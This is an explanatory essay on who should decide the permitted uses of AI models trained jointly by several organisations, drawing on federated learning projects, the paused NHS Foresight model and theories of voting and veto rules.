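# Who decides the permitted uses of a shared AI model when its members disagree

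## What members of a jointly trained model share and where they disagree

An AI model usually has one developer, who decides what other people may do with it. But hospitals, drug companies, universities and volunteers now train some models together, each supplying data, computing power or labour, and they sometimes disagree about how the model should be used. For example, one hospital may be content to let an insurer use the model, while another would consider that a betrayal of its patients.

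A *shared model* is one that several parties have trained in this way and on which each has some claim. Its *members* are the parties that contribute to it and take part in the arrangement that governs it, which may be a contract, a charter or a set of habits. One party, the *steward*, usually runs the model day to day. A *permitted use* is a purpose the arrangement allows. In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) pointed out that actors who pool datasets, computing resources or research talent may want a joint say over the model, particularly when their interests in its development and deployment differ.

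### How one model comes to have several contributors

The simplest way to train a model jointly is to pool data. Each member sends copies of its records to one place, and the steward trains a model on all of them. With sensitive records, this creates what Bluemke and colleagues call the copy problem: whoever receives a piece of information gains control over its use, and usually no technical barrier stops them from passing it on. Hospitals and banks have therefore looked for ways to train together while each keeps its own records.

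Those ways depend on what a model consists of. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, and the *weights* are the adjustable numbers in those steps. Large models have billions of them. During training, a program measures how wrong the model's outputs are on some examples. It then computes a *gradient*, which lists how much the error would change for a slight increase in each weight. The program adjusts every weight slightly to lower the error, then repeats the process. An *update* is the change in the weights that a stretch of training produces.

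Updates can travel without the records behind them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, built a method on this fact and named it *federated learning*. They had phones in mind. In each round a server sends the current weights to the participants, each participant trains on its own records and sends back the result, and the server averages what it receives:

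$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

Here $w^k_{t+1}$ stands for the weights participant $k$ sends back, $n_k$ for the number of examples it holds, and $n$ for the total number of examples. Adding the average update to the old weights gives the same result, and *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) uses that form. Suppose one hospital holds 3,000 records and another holds 1,000. If training at the first raises a weight by 0.4 and training at the second lowers it by 0.4, the shared weight rises by 0.2, a change that neither hospital's training produced.

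Members gain a better model and some privacy from joint training. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models from the same starting weights, each on its own 600 images, and found that the average of the two made markedly smaller errors on the full training set than either model alone. When the models started from different weights, averaging them produced a bad model. The privacy is only partial because, as they noted, the non-zero entries of a gradient in a simple text model can reveal exactly which words a person typed.

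Four American cancer centres use the method in the Cancer AI Alliance. Fred Hutch (2026), a member, describes a pilot by the radiation researcher Clemens Grassberger, who wants to predict which patients with cancer in their bones would benefit most from early radiation. He develops the model on Fred Hutch data and sends it to the other centres. Each centre trains it on roughly 70% of its own de-identified data, returns the weights for merging, and tests the merged model on the remaining 30%. The alliance's data cover over a million patients, according to Dana-Farber, another member. Drug companies use the same arrangement commercially. Science News reports in *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* that five of them joined to train a protein-structure model on proprietary data while keeping their company secrets.

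Members can contribute hardware instead of data. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report a run in which 330 contributed machines, mostly consumer graphics processors on internet connections, trained a language model with 8.6 billion weights over 40 days. Each machine held only one slice of the model. The researchers write that no single party ever possesses the full weights, and they present the method as a route to collectively owned models. Control of the run was more centralized, however, because a single gatekeeper program admitted machines and the researchers' company, Pluralis Research, hosted the services that monitored the run and saved its progress.

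Members can also contribute labour. BigScience, a collaboration that the company Hugging Face coordinated in 2021–22, produced BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights. Over 1,200 people registered, and hundreds contributed directly to the project's releases, according to *BLOOM* (2022). A public grant supplied time on a French supercomputer. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues describe the project as a value-driven initiative in *BigScience* (2022), and participants defined their shared values through a consensus-based process, according to *Stronger Together* (2023). A volunteer who owned no data or computing hardware could therefore have helped shape both the model and its principles.

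### Why yes to training is not yes to every use

A model's weights do not restrict it to the purpose it was made for. Training lowers the model's error on examples, and the resulting procedure turns inputs into outputs for anyone who runs it. If Grassberger's model works, it will estimate a patient's risk from their data. A clinician could use that estimate to decide whom to treat first, and an insurer with the same weights could use it to decide whom to turn away, although nobody at the alliance has proposed this. A later holder can also train the weights further on new examples or feed the output into a larger system. A general language model has learned from text on nearly every subject, so it has even more possible uses, too many for its contributors to list.

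When members agree to "the project", then, they may be agreeing to quite different things. Four questions need separate answers:

- Which data may training draw on?
- Which updates may enter the model?
- May the members release the model, and to whom?
- What may people use it for?

Existing projects carefully address who controls the use of data. Apheris, in *Federated Network*, a page about the network it operates for drug companies, promises that data holders set the policies on which computations may run on their data. *FlexOlmo* (2025) goes further by allowing data to be excluded after training. Each data owner trains a separate part of a language model, and users can include or leave out that part when they run it. This gives an owner control over whether its data contribute to an answer, but it does not by itself distinguish a hospital's request from an insurer's.

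The rules for admitting updates tend to be technical. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion weights that anyone with the equipment could help train. The organisers expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors. A validator program scores updates by measuring the model's error on small batches of data before and after applying them, then selects the contributions for each round. It also penalises participants who appear not to have trained on their assigned data. These checks catch poor work and cheating, but participants' views on uses such as military contracts don't affect their scores. The team then released the weights under an Apache licence, which lets later users apply the model to any purpose, including those a participant may oppose.

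Members of a jointly trained model can agree on its data, its updates and sharing its weights without agreeing on how it may be used. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) describes a hypothetical clinical research group that trains a model to predict psychiatric diagnoses, such as depression, from recordings of patients' voices. Suppose several hospitals train this model together. They agree to use anonymised records and recordings that their patients volunteered for research, and to include every hospital's updates because each improves the model. They also agree to share the weights with outside organisations, thinking of clinics that could diagnose depression sooner. An insurance company then obtains a copy and runs it on the voices of people who call its telephone hotline, as one input to its risk assessment.

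The hospitals have all kept their word. They agreed to collect data, train a model and hand it over, but none of those decisions addressed insurance. European data protection law, as Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier read it, does not reliably fill this gap. It does not restrict the transfer of an anonymous model, and although it does cover the scoring of a particular applicant, applicants often have to consent or go without insurance. The scenario is hypothetical, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite UK Biobank, a large store of health data, as having shared anonymised datasets with insurers. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) describes a related concern, "purpose drift", the reuse of data beyond what patients reasonably expected.

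The Serpentine gallery's Choral Data Trust built a training dataset with 15 British choirs, appointed a data steward and took legal advice on governance. This was a careful process by the standards of the field, but Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026) observe in *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* that the choirs do not decide who may adapt the resulting model, on what terms it circulates or what happens to it after the exhibition. Across the artists' trusts and cooperatives they examined, contributors had established consent to training, but governance of the trained model remained unsettled.

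For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on federated learning between organisations. All said that legal contracts governed their projects, with terms on training, data, and access to and use of the model. Kuo and colleagues still name usage and ownership as the most important question once a system is running. Most networks avoid the hard part of that question by asking every member for a roughly equal contribution and giving every member the final model. Equal access is a sensible way to decide who gets a copy, but it gives the weights to several organisations that may have very different ideas about how to use them.

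The four questions are logically separate, but the order in which members decide them matters. If members first agree to release the model broadly, a later restriction on its use is much harder to enforce because copies are already in circulation.

### Three members and their objections

*Towards Value-Constrained Credit Assignment in Fully Delegated AI Cooperatives* (Yoon and Lim, 2026) describes AI cooperatives, which pool their members' data and computation to produce shared AI services. In its example, member A rejects military deployment, member B rejects insurance risk scoring, and member C rejects any use without fairness across demographic groups. Yoon and Lim conclude that the cooperative should screen each member's training updates against that member's values, but the same three positions also create a dispute over how the shared model may be used.

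Suppose A, B and C have jointly trained a general model, and an insurer offers to pay to use it. B refuses. A has no objection to insurers and would like the money. C won't decide until it knows how the model treats different groups of applicants. When a defence ministry later makes an offer, A refuses, B is willing to talk, and C again asks how the model treats different groups. A and B have each ruled out a purpose, and anyone can check whether a proposed use has that purpose by reading its description. C's condition applies to every purpose, including those A and B like, and checking it requires measurements on the people the use would affect.

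The cooperative can get stuck even when all three members are reasonable. If any member can veto a use, the cooperative loses both customers and perhaps others, but if no member can, each one's data and processors will eventually be used for something it rejects.

### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about values

Some of these arguments are about facts, such as whether a use will cause harm, to whom, and how often. Others are about values, such as whether the harm is acceptable given what the use achieves. The two sound much the same in a meeting because in both cases one member says the use is harmful and another says it is fine.

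A and B disagree over the insurer's use of the model. B says the model will classify ordinary sadness as illness and raise people's premiums for no reason, and A doubts it. The cooperative could settle this by running the model on past applicants, comparing its scores with what later happened to them and counting the errors. If the scores turn out to be accurate, B may withdraw the objection, or may reply that insurers should not charge people more for an illness they did not choose, however predictable it is. Further trials cannot settle this second objection. Greater accuracy might even strengthen it, because more of the people paying extra would really be ill.

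Members can learn from evidence what a use does or would do, but to conclude that they should allow it, they also need a premise about how much the different outcomes matter. Observation does not supply that premise, a logical point that philosophers usually trace to David Hume. Two members who hold different premises can therefore accept every finding and reach opposite verdicts without either misreading the evidence.

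C's condition raises both kinds of question. For example, an illness might be present in 10% of one group of applicants and 20% of another, and a model might lead the insurer to refuse 80% of ill applicants and 10% of healthy ones in both groups. The error rates would be the same, but the insurer would refuse 17% of the first group (0.8 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%) and 24% of the second (0.8 × 20% + 0.1 × 80%). These rates can all be measured, but C must decide whether fairness requires equal error rates or equal refusal rates. As long as the illness is more common in one group, no model that distinguishes ill applicants from healthy ones at all can achieve both.

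One way to tell whether a dispute is about facts or values is to ask a member which finding would change its mind. If A opposes military use because targeting errors kill civilians, it can name, at least in principle, an error rate low enough for it to accept that use. If A is a pacifist, no error rate would change its mind, so another study would be pointless. The test is imperfect. People do revise their values after learning something, especially about those whom a decision hurts, and how much proof a member demands depends partly on how bad it thinks a mistake would be. The available evidence can also be too weak to settle a factual dispute, as often happens with forecasts about a new use.

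Kuo and colleagues found this mixed kind of disagreement in working projects. Some people at the organisations were drawn to federated learning because it could overcome regulatory limits on sharing data. Others resisted because they cared about the intentions behind those limits. Showing that no records leave an organisation addresses a factual worry about leaks, but it does little to reassure someone who thinks the rules exist to prevent this kind of joint exploitation. Because each organisation's legal team had to approve, a disagreement inside one organisation could hold up all the others. Members can agree beforehand on a trial to resolve a factual dispute and on the result that would count, but for a dispute about values they need a rule for deciding or someone with a recognised claim to decide.

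## Who has a claim to set the permitted uses

Suppose the hospitals that trained the voice model for depression meet to decide whether the insurer may use it. They first have to settle who gets a vote, because several parties can give a reason why the decision belongs to them. The hospitals contributed the recordings and the training. A steward keeps the model running. Its scores would affect the insurer's callers, clinics already use it to diagnose patients, and a government makes the law for all of them.

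The contributors, the steward, the people a use affects, the users and the public authorities may each claim a right to set the permitted uses. They rely on five main arguments, and a party can use more than one. A clinic that uses the model, for example, can appeal to its knowledge of its patients, its control over what it does with each score, or its stake in keeping the service. Other parties can make the same arguments.

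### The people who made it

Most people accept that whoever makes a thing may decide what to do with it. The members made the shared model, so on this argument they may decide what it is for. If an insurer wants to use the model without the hospitals' consent, the hospitals can reply that the insurer did none of the work of making it.

The argument helps much less when the makers disagree, because it gives each hospital the same kind of claim. It also has trouble with contributions that have blended together. The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagined pouring a can of tomato juice into the sea until it had spread evenly, and asked whether he would then own the sea or just have lost his juice. A hospital whose records slightly changed every weight in the model has a similar problem. The argument's defenders can reply that the hospitals agreed to mix their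 contributions, and that people who build something together by agreement usually own it together. This is a good reply, but it bases the claim on the agreement rather than the contribution, and the hospitals' agreement does not mention insurers.

The hospitals' patients also contributed, since the recordings are of their voices. They gave the hospitals the recordings for research, and a hospital cannot pass on a wider permission than it received. If contributing recordings gives the members authority over the model's uses, the patients' contribution also limits that authority.

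### The people who understand it or run it

A steward can argue that decisions should go to whoever is most likely to get them right, and that it can best judge a proposed use because it knows the most about how the model works and where it fails. For example, if the model mistakes a heavy cold for depression, the steward's engineers will probably notice first.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund called this reasoning the expert/boss fallacy, because someone may know better than everyone else and still have no right to give them orders. The objection is especially strong in disputes about values, since an engineer's training doesn't settle whether insurers should charge people more for being ill. Busy members may sensibly hand the whole question to someone better informed, as patients do with surgeons, but the steward's authority then comes from the members' consent, which they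 can take back.

Competence also depends on the question, so the argument favours users on some matters and the steward on others. A clinic, for example, probably knows more than the steward about how a false diagnosis affects a teenager.

The steward can make a different argument, based on control. In dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal argues that when an AI system causes harm, responsibility should fall on those who controlled the relevant choices. He assigns training and release to model developers, permissions and deployment to the companies that build products, and deliberate misuse to users. He is writing about blame and regulation, and doesn't claim that controllers should choose the permitted uses. That conclusion requires the added premise that nobody should have to answer for someone else's choice. On that premise, if the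 steward will be blamed for the insurer's scores, it should decide whether the insurer gets them.

The added premise is too strong, though it looks fair. A trustee controls a family's money and answers for every payment, yet has to follow terms that someone else wrote. People can also gain control for reasons unrelated to a right to decide. For example, one hospital may hold the model's weights only because it had a spare server. And since the members choose where to keep the model, its location can hardly show who should have made that choice.

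A steward that will have to answer for a use should be able to refuse it, even if every member approves. This right to refuse doesn't entitle the steward to run the model for a use that the members have forbidden.

Once members publish the weights, each person who downloads a copy controls what it does. The developer, as dri.es points out, can neither withdraw every copy nor monitor how the copies are used. Under the control argument, a defence ministry that downloaded the model would therefore have the right to decide on military use. A pacifist member would reasonably object that publishing the weights gave the ministry only the ability to use the model for military purposes.

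### The people a use affects

Callers to the insurer's hotline did not train the model and do not run it, but they may pay more for insurance because of it. Their claim to help set its permitted uses rests on the principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests.

It is hard to decide who counts as "affected." Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), pointed out that the obvious reading is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends on who decides. If the hospitals alone decide and refuse the insurer, no caller is affected by a score, so it seems no caller needed a vote. But if callers had been given a vote, they might have been outvoted, and a score would then have affected them. Goodin therefore argued that the principle must cover everyone whom any possible decision might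 affect, and he accepted that this comes close to giving everyone a vote on everything. A general model might serve an insurer this year and an army next year, so it is hard to name anyone the principle would exclude.

Critics treat that result as a reason to drop the principle or narrow it. Decades earlier, Nozick had offered a counterexample in which four men propose to a woman. Her answer will change all of their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries, so being affected by a decision is not enough to earn a vote on it. Some theorists would instead give the vote to the people who must obey a rule. That keeps the electorate small, but a rule on permitted uses binds the members and the users, so the callers would have no vote despite having a great deal to lose.

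Nozick's example works because everyone already agrees that the choice of husband is the woman's alone. An insurer would like to claim the same right over its choice of customers, and the hospitals over their model, but whether they have that right is what's in dispute, so the example can't settle the question.

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey gave a more useful reply in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), arguing that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. A caller who could lose her insurance would then have much more say than a stranger who might someday call. Nobody has a precise scale for stakes, and the parties would argue over any proposed scale. A rough version is still workable because people can have influence without voting. The hospitals could tell callers that the model exists, hear their objections before approving the insurer, and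 let each caller refuse a score.

### Public authorities

Callers can also influence the permitted uses through the government they elect. The democratic argument is that public authorities should set these uses, because when people disagree about a rule they must all live under, the fair way to settle it is a procedure that gives each of them an equal say. Elections come closer to this than a meeting of hospitals does.

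Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, give some support to the first step. They argue that societies stay stable despite lasting disagreement because they have ways of resolving conflicts. They reject the view that members of a society share a deep objective and disagree only because they misunderstand one another, and they warn that trying to align everyone may end with one group imposing its values on others. This is a reason to look for a fair procedure instead of waiting for agreement, but it does not by itself favor a government's procedure over the consortium's own.

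The democratic argument also depends on the public authority being impartial. Governments buy and fund AI models and supply data for them. A defence ministry that wants to use the cooperative's model belongs to the same government that would decide whether it may. Members may also be in several countries with different laws. A defender of the argument can reply that courts, regulators and parliaments check ministries, if imperfectly, and that no private body has even that much of a public mandate.

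Even a fully legitimate law can allow a use without requiring it. If parliament permits insurers to score voices, the hospitals can legally help or refuse. The democratic argument is therefore strong when an authority forbids a use that the members want, but much weaker as a reason for members to accept a use that the law merely allows. Most disputes between members concern uses that the law allows but does not require.

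### Writing, interpreting and enforcing a rule

Deciding the permitted uses involves at least three powers: writing the rules, interpreting them and enforcing them. Suppose the hospitals agree on a rule that people may use the voice model "for medical research only", and the insurer then proposes to study depression among its own customers. Someone has to decide whether this is medical research. If they decide it isn't and the insurer goes ahead anyway, someone has to enforce the rule, perhaps by cutting off the insurer's access.

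Different parties can hold these powers. The members might write the rule, a panel of doctors and patients might interpret it, and the steward might enforce it. The argument from competence is stronger for letting a panel apply a rule than for letting it choose the rule. Control matters most for enforcement, because a party that cannot stop a use cannot enforce a ban on it.

When a rule is vague, whoever interprets it may have more influence than the people who wrote it. This influence is easy to overlook because the interpretation seems to follow from the rule. If one member gets a restriction into the contract but leaves another member to interpret it, the restriction may give the first member very little protection.

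### Foresight: who approved what

The largest public dispute of this kind in Britain was over interpretation. It concerned Foresight, a generative model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Researchers at King's College London and University College London trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England. The records contain over 10 billion events, such as admissions, diagnoses and prescriptions, from November 2018 to December 2023, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*.

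Several parties contributed to the shared model. NHS England, which runs England's health service, supplied the records and the Secure Data Environment, a closed computing system in which approved researchers work. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but had no access to the data or the model. General practitioners (GPs), the family doctors who keep most patients' medical histories, had supplied records for research on Covid-19, and so contributed to the model without having joined the project that built it.

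Several bodies were involved in permitting the project. NHS England had signed a data sharing agreement for a programme on how Covid-19 and other health conditions affect one another. NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), the minutes of a June meeting of the advisers who review requests for its data, lists the charity Health Data Research UK as the applicant and 16 universities as data controllers. In law, a data controller decides why and how to process personal data. A separate group representing GPs had discussed the programme in June 2020 and July 2021.

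Foresight came later, in 2023 according to *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential. King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) reports that the researchers obtained approval from the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, which involved members of the public in the review. medConfidential found no mention of the model in the minutes of NHS England's advisers or the GPs' group from before the launch, and concluded that neither had reviewed it.

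King's announced the national pilot on 7 May 2025, and the model was already in training by 15 May. That day, officials told the advisers that the use of data was "novel" and that NHS England was still working on the governance of such projects, according to NHS England's *AGD minutes 15th May 2025* (2025).

### Foresight: who objected, and why

The objection came from the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners. David Wrigley, of the union's GP committee for England, said GPs had not known that data collected for Covid research was training an AI model. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reported that the committee asked NHS England to pause the processing and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator. NHS England agreed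 to pause while its own data protection officer carried out a review.

NHS England said in its defence that the GPs' advisory group had reviewed the data sharing agreement, according to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). Both this and the GPs' complaint can be true, because the group reviewed a programme of Covid research in 2020 and 2021, and medConfidential says Foresight started two years after the second review. The disagreement is over whether approval of the programme covered everything researchers later did under its name.

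NHS England also pointed out that only approved researchers could work in the secure environment, and that staff checked results before they left it. These measures address a serious worry about leaks. medConfidential notes that the dates on which a woman gave birth to three or more children are almost certainly unique to her, even with her name removed. But the GPs' main objection was to the purpose, and it would stand even if nobody could identify a patient. Kamila Hawthorne, chair of the RCGP (2025), said that GPs, as data controllers, wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope, in this case to train an AI programme".

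The GPs and the 16 universities were all data controllers. This is possible because the law assigns the role according to who determines the purpose of a particular piece of processing. A GP practice can be the controller of the records it keeps, and a university can be the controller of a study that uses them. Controller status therefore could not settle whose view of Foresight should prevail.

It was also unclear who spoke for the patients. A member of the public who had helped to review Foresight for the Data Science Centre welcomed it in the King's announcement, mentioning better prevention and support for people who struggle to get care. The GPs objected, citing patients' trust. Patients had little direct say because the national opt-out did not apply to data used for the pandemic, an exemption that medConfidential accepts was legitimate at the time. So even someone who thinks the affected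 people should decide would have had to choose between two sets of representatives whom the 57 million patients had not elected.

Two cabinet ministers praised the project in the announcement. Their praise gave it political support but was hardly a democratic decision about its scope. NHS England stopped the work within a month.

### What counts as Covid research

The rule in the dispute allowed the GP data to be used only for purposes related to Covid-19. The researchers accepted that this bound them. King's wrote that they were exploring how to expand the model's scope "responsibly" beyond Covid-related research. Yet the project's entry in a register kept by HDR UK mentions identifying people at high risk of disease and simulating clinical trials to predict the effect of changing medications. The researchers may have hoped to do this later, once they had wider permission. These uses also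 show how hard it is to limit a general model of medical histories to one disease.

NHS England had told the programme's researchers to start no new projects under the agreement, according to NHS England's *AGD minutes 5th June 2025* (2025). A week after that meeting it asked its advisers about eight other projects that were already in the consortium's own review. For each one, the advisers had to decide whether Covid was central enough. They supported a study of how patients with an irregular heartbeat used healthcare before and after the pandemic. On a study of Covid's effects on emergency visits for dental problems they split, with two in favour and the majority against. In the end they supported four projects and declined to support four. (medConfidential's complaint says that they turned down the majority.)

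Some of the disagreement may have come from vague paperwork, since the advisers noted for every project that the document did not make clear which datasets the researchers would use. But the advisers and the consortium's reviewers had the same rule and the same documents, and they still read the rule differently. The reviewers wanted the research to happen and could easily have read the rule more generously without any bad faith. This is a good reason not to let the people who propose a use interpret the limit on it.

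Several of the eight projects planned to build models, and the advisers also said that the data controller should know what people use a model's outputs for after the project ends. The Covid restriction applied to the data, and it was unclear how far it also applied to a model built from that data.

Only enforcement worked quickly, because the weights had stayed in NHS England's environment and it could stop the project in early June without anyone else's help. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Science Media Centre that such models "should remain under strict NHS control" because medical data is so hard to anonymise. The drawback is that NHS England, which had supplied the data, hosted the work and promoted the results, was now reviewing its own conduct. The GPs asked for a referral to the Information Commissioner so that someone else would review it.

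More than a year later, the matter appears to have no public conclusion. In August 2025 an NHS England official gave the advisers a verbal update in a confidential session and agreed to return with any further news, according to NHS England's *AGD minutes 7th August 2025* (2025). The following month the regulator released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model, according to the ICO's log entry *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025). A July 2026 copy of NHS England's web page still described Foresight as "currently paused", though NHS England had last edited the page a year earlier.

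### Who decides in practice

Most consortia never attract this much attention, and the best evidence on how they decide comes from Kuo and colleagues, who interviewed 21 people for 30 to 60 minutes each between May and September 2025. Ten worked for platforms that supply the software or services for joint training, seven were researchers, and only four came from the hospitals, banks and other organisations that own the data. The findings therefore reflect the views of the people who set up consortia more than those of ordinary members.

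Every deployment the researchers observed had a single trusted coordinator, which merged the updates and also handled contracts and admission. The coordinator was usually the member that led the consortium, though a platform sometimes shared the work. In larger consortia, an "inner circle" of organisations, typically those with the strongest technical skills or the largest investments, made the decisions.

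The competence and contribution arguments would both support such a group. The interviewee who described it, from a platform that serves healthcare, said the outer members "are just happy to participate because they see the benefits". That may well be true, and small members often have good reason to let others do the committee work. But this is the account of one person on the organising side, and it describes members who are getting what they want. It doesn't cover what happens when an outer member objects to a customer that the inner circle has approved.

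Another interviewee, from a financial organisation, said that outside partners "really didn't want to have to talk to other clients" and would deal only with the coordinator. This probably makes training easier to organise, but a bank may never learn that another bank shares its objection to some use, while the coordinator hears from both. This gives the coordinator a good deal of influence over permitted uses, even if the contract gives it no say in them.

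### Different bodies for different questions

Perhaps no single party has the best claim. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water for generations without dividing them into private plots or handing them to the state. In the lasting arrangements she described, most of the people subject to the everyday rules could help change them, disputes had a cheap local forum, and larger systems had several layers of organisation, each with its own tasks. Political scientists call a system *polycentric* when it has several formally independent centres of decision. Edella Schlager and Ostrom (1992) divided ownership of a resource such as a fishery into separate rights, so that someone may have the right to catch fish but not to set the season, exclude newcomers or sell.

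A polycentric arrangement for the voice model might let patients decide whether their recordings go in, and for what broad purpose. The hospitals would decide which uses to offer within that purpose. A panel that includes patients but nobody proposing the use would interpret the rule in doubtful cases. The steward could refuse to run a use, and could suspend one while the panel considers it. The law would rule out some uses for everybody. Each of the five arguments would then have to justify only the power it fits best, rather than the whole arrangement.

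Foresight is an awkward case for this view because it already had many centres of oversight. NHS England, the charity's approval board, the universities, the GPs' advisory group, NHS England's own advisers and the national regulator all helped oversee the programme. Yet a project reached training and a press launch before the GPs' representatives knew about it. A defender of polycentric governance can fairly blame unclear responsibilities rather than the number of bodies. Nobody had made it clear which body decided whether a new kind of project fell within the old approval, or who had to tell the others. A consortium that divides authority needs a rule for such cases, and the safest is probably to send any new kind of use back to everyone who approved the original purpose.

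Applying Ostrom's findings on fisheries to models raises a deeper difficulty. Fishing communities argue over how much each boat may catch, but nearly all of them want there to be fish next year. Use does not wear out a model's weights, so its members have little to ration and disagree instead about its purpose. The member that rejects military deployment and the member that would consider it have no shared stock that a compromise would protect. Dividing authority determines which body should hear their dispute, but that body will still need a way to decide it.

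## Deciding permitted uses by vote or veto

Members who agree that the decision is theirs still need a way to turn their opinions into one answer. Most groups vote, and the outcome depends heavily on how many votes a use needs to be permitted.

Suppose three customers approach the cooperative of A, B and C. A defence ministry wants the model to plan supply deliveries, and an insurer wants it to score applicants. An outside hospital wants it to decide which patients to treat first but refuses to test whether the model treats different groups fairly. The ministry and the insurer have run tests that satisfy C. Each member therefore objects to exactly one use.

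| Proposed use | A | B | C | By majority | By unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military logistics | no | yes | yes | permitted | blocked |
| Insurance scoring | yes | no | yes | permitted | blocked |
| Triage without a fairness test | yes | yes | no | permitted | blocked |

Majority voting permits all three uses, each by 2 to 1. Each member wins two of the three votes but loses the one on the only prohibition it asked for. If any member can veto a use, all three uses are prohibited and the cooperative has no customers.

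Which result is better depends on how strongly the members object. Suppose a permitted use is worth 1 to each member that accepts it and −*x* to the member that rejects it. Majority voting gives each member 2 − *x*, and unanimity gives each of them 0. All three are therefore better off with majority voting if *x* is below 2 and worse off if it is above 2. The votes don't measure *x*, because a member who mildly dislikes the army and a committed pacifist both vote no.

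Members can express some of this strength by trading votes. A might vote against the insurer if B votes against the ministry. Both customers are then rejected by 2 to 1, leaving only the triage, which A and B both accept. Each of them gets 1 instead of 2 − *x*, so the trade benefits them if *x* is more than 1. C gets the use it objects to and neither of the uses it wanted. Any two members can do this to the third, so a member's protection may depend on who approaches whom first.

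### Votes weighted by contribution

Members that contribute more data or processors often want more votes. If A has 50 votes, B has 30 and C has 20, and a use needs more than half to pass, A can block any use alone because B and C have only 50 votes between them. A use passes with 70 votes when only B objects and with 80 when only C objects. The cooperative therefore keeps only A's prohibition, refusing the ministry and accepting the other two customers.

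B's ten extra votes give it no more power than C. Either can pass a use with A's help, but the two cannot pass one without A, and neither can block one alone. Small changes to the threshold can shift power considerably. If exactly half the votes are enough, A can permit any use by itself but can no longer block one, because B and C together also have half. If a use needs 75 votes, B gains a veto and C still has none. Before they sign, members should therefore work out who can block a use, since their shares of the vote are a poor guide.

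### What it costs to require more agreement

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many people should have to agree to a collective decision. They considered someone who must choose a rule before knowing which decisions will come up, and who faces two kinds of cost. *External costs* are the losses this person expects from other people's decisions. *Decision-making costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement, plus the value of any good bargains the group fails to reach.

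External costs fall as more people have to agree. They reach zero at unanimity, since nobody will approve a decision that leaves them worse off. Decision-making costs rise at the same time. If a decision needs the agreement of $N_a$ people out of $N$, person $i$ should prefer the number that minimises the sum

$$C_i(N_a) + D_i(N_a)$$

where $C_i$ stands for the external costs and $D_i$ for the decision-making costs.

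Decision-making costs rise most steeply close to unanimity. If a use needs seven votes out of ten and one member demands too much for its support, the others can turn to someone else. If the use needs all ten votes, every member can hold out for most of the profit. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, Buchanan and Tullock mention towns where objections from 20% of nearby property owners can stop someone from changing the use of a plot. They note that the consent of 80% is much easier to get than the consent of everyone. A cooperative of ten hospitals could likewise let any two of them block a use. One hospital could then no longer hold up the rest by itself, but it also could not protect a principle that no other hospital shares.

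At the opposite extreme, any one person can act for the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock imagined a town where any resident can order repairs to his own street and everyone's property taxes pay for them. Residents order too many repairs because each gets the whole benefit and pays only a small part of the cost. Federated projects that give every member the final model can create this arrangement unintentionally. Unless the contract prevents it, a hospital with its own copy can let an insurer use the model and keep the entire fee, while all the hospitals share the loss of their patients' trust.

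In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the chapter that sets out the two costs, Buchanan and Tullock found no special reason to put the threshold just above half. The political scientist Douglas Rae offered one in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (1969). If each member is equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal, independently of the others, majority voting gives each member the best chance of getting the outcome they want. With three members, that chance is 75% under majority voting and 62.5% under unanimity. Rae's argument is good when losing a use one wants is as bad as suffering a use one opposes, but a member with a serious moral objection will not see the two as equal.

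The original analysis has a weakness of its own when applied to a cooperative, because it assumes that people choosing a rule can't predict which side they will be on later. A already knows that it will oppose military uses, so it will want a rule that protects it. Buchanan and Tullock accepted that their reasoning has little relevance to a society in which one predictable coalition already has the upper hand. Members can reduce the problem by choosing a threshold before any customer appears, though those with well-known principles will still have a fair idea which rule suits them.

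### Reversible and irreversible uses

A group can set different voting thresholds for different decisions. Buchanan and Tullock thought it rational to do so, and to require near-unanimity for decisions that could severely harm a person. They were thinking mainly of property rights. For a shared model, a good guide to the possible harm is whether members can revoke a permission, because revoking it limits how long a mistake can last.

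Suppose B loses *h* every month because of the insurer's use. If the steward keeps the weights, sends the insurer only scores and stops after three months unless the members vote to continue, B risks losing 3*h* before the next vote. If the cooperative gives the insurer the weights, the loss may continue for as long as anyone has a copy. A simple majority could reasonably approve the trial, but handing over the weights should require nearly everyone's consent. Vetoing the release also does less harm than it seems to, because members can reconsider a refusal next year but cannot take back a release.

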